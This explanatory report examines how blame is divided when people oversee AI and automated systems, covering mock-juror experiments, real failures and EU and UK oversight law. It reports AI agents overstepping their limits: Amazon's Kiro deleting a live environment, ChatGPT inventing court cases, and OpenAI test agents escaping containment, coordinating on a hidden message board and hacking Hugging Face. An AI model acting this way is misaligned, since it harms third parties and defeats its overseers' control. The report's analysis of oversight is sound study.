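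Having a choice also affects how responsible people feel. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, overseers with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash, but it is unclear whether they thought the AI was responsible instead. According to the abstract, responsibility ratings for the AI and its developer did not change with the number of actions. The results section confirms this for the developer but reports a significant difference in ratings of the AI between people with one action and people with six. It doesn't specify which group rated the AI as more responsible.

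### When the reviewer overrules an AI that was right

Reviewers can also get into trouble by rejecting good advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had failed to notice bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the jurors' verdicts depended on the AI:

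- If no AI was involved, just over 56% sided with the patient.
- If an AI had also missed the bleeding, half did.
- If the AI had found the bleeding, nearly three-quarters did.

Some jurors also learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported that a scan was clear. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors.

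Blame also depends on the order of the work. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist disagreed. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after looking at the scan only once, when the AI had already flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. The patient suffered the same harm in both cases. Giving some credit for an independent first look seems reasonable, but the payments supervisor has no time to take one.

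These results give reviewers a reason to agree with the AI. A supervisor who approves a forged invoice would probably look much worse if the agent had marked it "hold" than if it had marked it "pay". Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, worries that radiologists will avoid disagreeing with AI for this reason, and that patients will undergo unnecessary tests.

Professional judges might think differently from jurors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after chemotherapy, then rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have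 made the same decision.

When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. Americans' ratings averaged 5.45 for accepting and 4.74 for rejecting, and German physicians' ratings averaged 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were about the same. The American results replicate those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

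A doctor who rejects the standard dose is also departing from normal treatment, which could explain some of the lower rating but can't explain all of it. When doctors gave an unusual dose, Americans and German physicians rated them more favorably if an AI had recommended it than if they had overruled an AI to give it. German laypeople made no significant distinction. So an AI's agreement seems to give a doctor some protection, even when other doctors are judging.

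### When people blame the AI more

Other experiments found more blame for the AI than for the person. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) helps to explain why. After reading about an AI that hacked bank accounts, participants scored the AI and its user separately for blame, from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 87 and the AI scored 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, the AI scored 74 and the user scored 50.

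Carro and Lagnado then recruited new participants and swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking.

| Part played in the hacking | Blame if a person did this | Blame if an AI did this |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked on those orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack in order to get the money | 94 | 74 |

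In every row, the person gets more blame than the AI for the same role. But an AI that chose a criminal method still gets more blame than a user who only asked for money. So people can be harder on humans in general and still put most of the blame on the AI in a particular case. Carro and Lagnado, like Nyilasy and colleagues, suspect that humans get more blame because they seem more autonomous. A person ordered to hack can refuse, and participants may have doubted that an AI could.

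The agent at the invented company pays any invoice that matches a purchase order because somebody told it to. That is closer to following orders than to choosing a method, so these results suggest that people would blame whoever wrote the instruction. The hacking stories don't include anyone who checks the AI's work, though, so they can't show how much of that blame people would assign to the supervisor.

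People also blame machines more when no human shares control. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 people who read about single-driver crashes blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites another study in which people judged a crash more harshly and thought the victims deserved more compensation if automation had caused it. These results are more consistent with the work of Awad and colleagues than they first appear. In their second study, a fully autonomous car got 76 points, while a machine that shared control with a person got 60 as the main driver and 49 as the backup.

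It is less clear whether people blame an AI more if it seems to have a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found in three studies that they do, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. Nyilasy and colleagues found that seeing a mind in the AI didn't explain their results, but their question was slightly different. They were testing why people hold a human more responsible when the teammate is an AI than when it is another human.

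Using AI can increase or reduce the blame a firm receives. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes a study in which people blamed a service robot less than a human employee for the same mistake and thought the company should bear more of the responsibility. But the review also cites evidence that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and are less inclined to blame the organization.

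### Who is judging, and whom can they choose?

People judge others more severely than themselves. In the fourth lending experiment, participants gave an employee called Jo 64 points for a mistake made with an AI, but only 56 to themselves in the same position. If the supervisor and an internal investigator disagree about the forged invoice, this tendency may be part of the reason.

How much people blame the user also depends on who else they can blame. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, participants blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. Blame for the user also fell, from 50 points to 28, when the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants could give everyone a high score, so the scoring did not force them to lower the user's.

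Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people divide fault when they can no longer blame the AI. They first asked 199 mock jurors to divide 100% of the fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% of jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

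One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the company's AI. When the AI was no longer on the list, the company would have had 55% if it had simply taken over the AI's share. Instead, the juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell by 10 percentage points.

Most jurors were less extreme. In 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had assigned fault to the AI, jurors moved at least some of it to the user or the victim. Many of them had merely scaled up everyone's share in proportion. If those increases don't count, the figure falls to 27%. Which figure is right depends on whether the company ought to absorb all of its AI's fault, a moral and legal question that the experiment can't settle.

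A responsibility matrix that bars AI from the A (accountable) role does something similar to what Nguyen and colleagues did. It removes the AI, for good reasons, from the list of those who can answer for the payment, which leaves the supervisor as the only candidate on the row for approving payments. But it doesn't ensure that the AI's share goes to the people who chose and configured it.

### Is the blame misplaced?

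The extra points given to the human could be fair or unfair, because the stories leave out who could have prevented the mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues think that participants had no good reason to favor either teammate and should have split the responsibility evenly, but this is doubtful. Participants may have assumed that a bank employee could overrule the AI, which would be true in many banks. They may also have thought that an AI can't be responsible for anything, in which case even 65 points for the human would be too few.

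The pattern of blame that Awad and colleagues found is harder to defend. A car can't deserve blame, so blaming it less does no harm. But the lower ratings also covered the manufacturer, whose machine had failed in the same way whether or not a person was on board. The manufacturer would deserve less blame only if it could reasonably count on that person to step in, and research on how badly people monitor automation suggests that it often can't.

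Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) measured perceived control directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They asked 250 people about a car that had driven itself for a long time, then suddenly signalled the driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. In different versions, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast or reading the news, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

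Participants held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive drivers, even though they recognized that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. They didn't shift any responsibility to the car or its manufacturer, which both scored more than 50 points below the driver. The extra blame is defensible for a driver who chose to read the news, because it can be traced to that choice. It is less defensible for a driver whose mind wandered during a long, dull trip, but participants treated the two much the same.

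Even this isn't conclusive, because Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility broadly, covering legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Watching the road was the driver's job whether or not anyone could have done it well, so some participants may have been rating whose job it was rather than who was at fault. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) found that blame for a wrong AI-supported decision did depend on whether people thought each party had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. People may therefore take control into account when the question is clearly about blame.

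Together, the experiments make it likely that a person who shares a failure with an AI will get more of the blame than the AI does, at least if both missed the same error and the AI didn't choose the method. But they don't show that this blame is misplaced. That would require a standard for who had enough control and knowledge to deserve it, and none of the experiments varied a reviewer's workload. A score of 65 out of 100 would probably be too harsh for the payments supervisor, who had 21 seconds, and too lenient for the pharmacist who approved an overdose while on the phone to a friend.

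## Who took the blame in real failures of automated work?

Participants in the blame experiments had nothing at stake. When automated work fails in a real organization, someone may lose a business or go to prison, and the people assigning blame often have an interest in who receives it. For each of five such failures, this section describes what the system did, whom others blamed, who had set the conditions and who suffered the consequences.

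### Amazon's coding agent

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system customers use. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's report. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would have, in this incident or in a second one with another AI tool.

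Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work, and called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Afterwards it required peer review for access to production (live) systems.

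The two accounts differ mainly over what to call the failure. Amazon accepts that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that an AI tool was involved, though it calls the tool's involvement a coincidence. "User error" suggests that the engineer did something wrong, but engineers often work with permissions that somebody else has set up, so whoever made the error may not have been the person using Kiro. Amazon doesn't identify who configured the access in its statement.

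Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Its public statements don't establish whether Kiro asked this time or, if it did, what the engineer saw. If the engineer did approve the deletion, that would not be unusual, since few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a plainly dangerous command.

Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same mistake but replied that an agent made this one. The reply has some merit, because an engineer who had to delete a live system by hand might well have stopped to reconsider. Permissions that were tolerable for a person may therefore be too broad for an agent.

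The Decoder suggests that the new peer review is hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation of "user error". The review is weak evidence by itself, because companies also add checks after ordinary human mistakes. But deciding whether a change needs a second approver is management's job, and management had also encouraged people to use the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of employees to use Kiro each week and tracked how many did. Amazon also sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a "peer", or whether the rule covers an agent's access to production.

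A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error but added that its own systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

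### The safety driver in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The NTSB, the federal agency that investigated the crash, gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

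The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but didn't identify her as a pedestrian, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to respond. But The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* reported that Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and kept its own software from braking immediately in an emergency, relying on the driver instead. In Volvo's simulations, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 tests.

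Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

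Vasquez's lawyers said that she was listening to a television show, not watching it, and was checking work messages on another phone. If so, Uber would deserve more of the blame for giving her a second thing to watch. The investigators concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. She pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the two accounts.

If the investigators' account is right, Vasquez deserves some of the blame. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), so she was still within the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described. If she was on her phone for the whole trip, fatigue doesn't explain her inattention.

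But Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. A few months earlier it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and its managers seldom reviewed the recordings of drivers at work. Visual Expert, which analyzes the role of human perception in accidents, criticized the NTSB for accepting this evidence and still giving the driver's conduct as the probable cause. The NTSB's chair had called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that did not put safety first, but only the driver got a criminal record.

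### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software without any AI, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who were mostly self-employed, ran the branches and entered their sales, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster.

The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses that came from their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any losses that their assistants caused. In practice, the Post Office treated almost every shortfall as the subpostmaster's debt unless they could prove otherwise. They usually couldn't, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the data that might have revealed a software fault. In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in the Horizon software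 could make accounts show shortfalls that didn't exist, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, England. When shortfalls began to appear in 2004, he called the Post Office's helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer and lost in 2007. The court also ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

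Others went to prison. Courts convicted more than 900 people on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. In an unusual step, Parliament overturned convictions by statute in 2024, accepting that this might clear a few people who really had stolen. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Taxpayer-funded compensation passed £1 billion that year.

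Many subpostmasters had pleaded guilty to false accounting, and some had signed accounts they knew were wrong. But a branch couldn't move on to its next trading period until the subpostmaster declared that the books balanced. Anyone who reported an unexplained shortfall risked having to pay it or losing the branch. Those who signed chose to do so, much as Aristotle's sailors chose to throw their cargo overboard in a storm. They may deserve a little blame for the false statement, but signing it isn't evidence of theft.

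The contract worked like an A in a responsibility matrix, because it made subpostmasters answerable for figures they couldn't investigate or correct. They were worse off than the payments supervisor. They were arguably also worse off than the operators in Elish's cases, who had made mistakes that contributed to an accident, because some subpostmasters had to answer for losses that never took place.

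### Lawyers who didn't look up the cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for his research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz couldn't practice in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, and didn't check that the decisions existed.

The airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find some of the cited decisions, and Judge Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca and a colleague filed text that ChatGPT had supplied as the decisions. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the two had admitted what they had done soon after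 the airline's lawyers raised the problem.

Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, and his firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases. This might reduce his blame for the first brief, but not for standing by the decisions after two warnings.

LoDuca's position looks more like the supervisor's, because he signed work that somebody else had prepared with an AI. But he had only a handful of citations to check, and any lawyer can look up a case. His signature truthfully assigned him responsibility for the brief, because he could have checked it and didn't.

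Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow and removed them from the case. One had added citations from ChatGPT, the other two had let the filings go out under their names, and none of the three had checked the citations. The judge didn't sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about the risk and required them to get approval before using AI for research.

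In both cases the lawyers took the blame, which seems right based on the public record. A firm would be harder to excuse if it made a junior lawyer file thirty briefs a day.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several of its models when agents escaped the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

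No human told the agents to do this, but people at OpenAI had decided how to test them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had used weaker safeguards than in its public products because it wanted to learn what the models could do. It had also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. Axios reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that responders traced the activity to agents using the board. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. When a related security incident began on July 5, the leaders who handled it didn't know the board existed, according to OpenAI.

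California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the company rather than the on-call staff, who would make convenient scapegoats because they had looked at an alert and let the test continue. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

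OpenAI objected that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta had reported that their models also hacked real systems during testing. Those reports could matter when a court considers what counted as reasonable care in the industry. But the objection is a weak moral defense, for the reason Thompson gave: if it excused OpenAI, it would excuse every lab that did the same.

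OpenAI has conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led to a faster response, but that is not an admission that it should have understood them at the time. Whether it should have is the harder question for the court, and the attorney general has yet to prove his case.

Hugging Face has suffered the most visible harm so far. The agents broke into its systems, and it found that someone had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). If California wins, each defendant could owe $2,500 for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

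Suing OpenAI puts the blame at the level where somebody could have changed the tests. But it doesn't identify who inside the company should have held the A (accountable) role for stopping the tests, and OpenAI could still privately blame the on-call staff.

### Which of them were moral crumple zones?

The Horizon case was a moral crumple zone on a huge scale. Subpostmasters took the blame for years while the Post Office defended its software, and they had almost no means of finding out what had gone wrong. The sanctioned lawyers were not in a crumple zone, because they could easily have checked the citations. In the OpenAI case, public blame has gone to the organization that had the most control, whatever the court decides about liability.

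The Tempe crash is partly an example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez probably deserved some blame, but she alone received a criminal penalty. Uber had made her the last safeguard and done little to check that she could act as one. Someone who believes her lawyers' account would consider the crash more like the Horizon case.

Nobody can tell from the public record how much blame the engineer in the Kiro case deserved. Calling the outage user error protects the technology's reputation, as a moral crumple zone does. But the public doesn't know who set the engineer's permissions, whether the engineer saw a warning, or whether Amazon disciplined anybody. If the engineer ignored a clear request to confirm the deletion, much of the blame is fair.

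These five failures are known because journalists, courts or public investigators looked into them, so they can't show how often people take the blame unfairly. Cases where a reviewer catches the error rarely make the news. The worst crumple zones may also be missing, because when a person takes all the blame for a system's failure, it looks like ordinary human error. Horizon's failures, for example, looked for years like hundreds of unrelated thefts.

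The table shows whether the people or organizations that took the blame in each case met the test for an A. For the lawyers, it covers those who signed the filings.

| | Kiro: the engineer | Tempe: the safety driver | Horizon: a subpostmaster | Invented citations: the lawyers | Hugging Face attack: OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Probably | Yes | No: could not correct the accounts | Yes | Yes |
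| Practical ability | Unknown | Partly: she could brake, but attention fades | No | Yes | Yes, before the agents escaped |
| Time | Unknown | Probably, if she was watching the road | More time would not have helped | Yes | Yes: weeks between the first signs and the attack |
| Information | Unknown | Partly: she could see the road, but the software did not recognize the danger | No | Yes | Partly: different teams held different pieces |
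| Competence | Probably | Probably | Not for finding software faults | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from penalty | Unknown | Unknown | No: risked debt, dismissal or prosecution | Yes, as far as is known | Disputed: the state alleges a culture of growth before safety |
| Moral crumple zone? | Cannot be settled | Partly | Yes | No | No |

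## Does the law ask for real control or only for a named person?

Under their contract, the subpostmasters were responsible for figures they had no means of checking. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United Kingdom now set standards for people who oversee automated decisions, and these could rule out some similar assignments of responsibility. But the standards exist to protect the people a decision affects, so they help reviewers only indirectly, and they cover only some kinds of work.

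These laws probably do little for the payments supervisor. The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits, and to AI in some regulated products. Data protection law covers decisions about people, whereas most suppliers are companies. The benefits caseworker, who approves AI-drafted refusals after reading only a summary, is a better test of what these laws require.

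### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

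- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Giving the job to someone with no authority to refuse anything would therefore break the law as well as the rules of a RACI chart.

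Organizations may still respond with only a name. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, published a warning that when teams need to document their overseers under Article 26, they "point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough". This is a practitioner's impression rather than a survey finding, but it illustrates how an organization can name an overseer without giving that person real control.

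Neither article mentions time or workload. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively in 21 seconds per case, or that "support" includes enough colleagues to share the work. The deployer might reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organize its own resources. But that freedom covers how the deployer carries out oversight, so it is a weak defense for an arrangement that makes effective oversight impossible.

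Article 14 is also mostly about understanding the system rather than the case. The caseworker could know all the AI's weaknesses and still not know that the summary left out a doctor's letter in the file.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent, trained people with authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This resembles a maker-checker control with two checkers. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where mistakes can be especially serious.

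### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't amend Article 14 or Article 26, but it changed some related rules.

The Act used to require providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", and needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent. The change matters more to people like the payments supervisor, because the literacy duty was one of the few parts of the Act that applied to them.

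The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some products if other EU product law provides equivalent protection. Many existing systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties, which apply to a system already on the market before the relevant deadline only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the benefits office already has its AI and doesn't significantly change the design, the caseworker could wait until then for the duties to apply.

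### When is human involvement meaningful?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented.

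The word "solely" gives organizations a reason to add a human. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a London local government report on the UK rules, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated. If a signature were enough, the benefits office could avoid the restrictions by putting the caseworker's name on every refusal.

Regulators have tried to prevent this. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote in 2019 that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation instead of "routinely" applying it. When someone asks for a human to reconsider an automated decision, European guidance quoted by the ICO requires the reviewer to have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and to assess the relevant data thoroughly. The caseworker's summary would not meet that standard.

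The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, after the credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her a score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the details secret and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

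The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Lenders could in principle ignore a score, and sometimes refused people with good ones, as JD Supra reported at the time of the referral. Without that rule, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, could avoid explaining it because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information.

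The Court thus gave more weight to what happened in practice than to the bank's formal power to decide. This reasoning suggests that the AI may be making the caseworker's decisions, even though the caseworker approves them. But the case involved two separate companies, and the Court didn't say how carefully a bank employee must review a score. Its test also measures how much the score influences the decision rather than how carefully a person reviews it, so a caseworker who reads every file and nearly always agrees with an excellent AI could look much like one who never opens a file.

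### The United Kingdom's version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This part of the Act came fully into force on February 5, 2026.

The new wording makes it harder to pass off a signature as a human decision, but the law now requires a human decision in fewer cases. Organizations may make many significant decisions automatically if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The change gives people less protection before a decision. It may help reviewers, though, because an organization that can lawfully automate a decision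 has less reason to pretend that a person made it. Decisions that use sensitive data remain more restricted, so the benefits office, which handles health records, would still need a real reviewer or a specific legal basis.

The ICO considers involvement meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. In March 2026, the regulator released a draft update of its detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation, and it plans a statutory code. Ministers can also specify, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, which could raise or lower the standard. In May, the ICO (2026) acknowledged evidence that organizations were applying the idea inconsistently.

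The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A working "reject" button would satisfy that test, even if the person had 21 seconds to use it.

The table compares these rules with the six-part test for an A (accountable) role.

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidance | UK Act, with the ICO's test | UK intelligence services |
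|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: a chance to influence is enough |
| Practical ability | Yes: override and stop | Yes: actual influence | Yes: real influence beforehand | Partly |
| Time | Not mentioned, perhaps implied | Not mentioned, but a thorough assessment takes time | Not mentioned, perhaps implied | No |
| Information | Mostly about the system | Yes: the relevant data | Partly: enough to consider whether the output is appropriate | No |
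| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Freedom from penalty | No | No | No | No |

None of these rules explicitly requires enough time or freedom from penalty, the two things the payments supervisor lacks most. So even if the rules covered supplier payments, the company could meet most of their explicit requirements without giving the supervisor either.

### Who pays when the reviewer misses something?

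Under rules like *respondeat superior*, the employer generally pays if an employee's mistake at work harms an outsider. In many countries the victim can sue the employee too, but the employer usually has more money and better insurance.

Employers can sometimes try to recover the damages they paid from the employee who caused the harm. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court held that a truck driver who had injured his father at work had to reimburse their employer, whose insurer had paid the father. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or willful misconduct. German courts generally spare employees who were only slightly negligent and split the loss when the negligence was more serious.

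In the forged invoice case, the company itself lost the $30,000. It might try to recover the money from the supervisor, but firing them would be easier. An employed reviewer is more likely to lose a job, a license or a good reputation than to pay damages. Much of this protection from damages depends on being an employee, and most subpostmasters were not employees.

The AI Act's fines also fall mainly on organizations. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the reviewer's conduct may become part of the deployer's defense. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely a person followed the provider's oversight instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. A deployer could then argue that it had appointed a competent reviewer who failed to follow the instructions. That argument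 would sometimes be true, but it could also create a moral crumple zone.

A victim doesn't need a named reviewer to get compensation. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the site said the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

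The tribunal didn't have to find out who had configured or checked the chatbot. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since customers can't be expected to know which parts of a company's website to believe. The decision also weakens the argument that organizations need to put a person's name next to an AI's work so that victims can get compensation.

Companies may find it harder to recover their own losses from an AI vendor. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use for individuals, for example, told users to check outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. They also capped the company's liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was greater. Business contracts vary, and large customers can negotiate. If the invented company paid $12,000 a year for its agent under a similar cap, it would still bear at least $18,000 of the loss from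 the forged payment, even if the vendor were entirely at fault. The vendor could also point out that the supervisor had approved the payment.

Such a contract passes the risk to the company, not to the supervisor personally. But it gives the company a reason to keep requiring human approval for every payment, whether or not the approval catches anything.

### What is the human supposed to do?

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticize lawmakers who respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The mistake is assuming that a human and a machine together will have the strengths of both, when they can instead have the weaknesses of both, especially when the human has to keep up with a fast machine.

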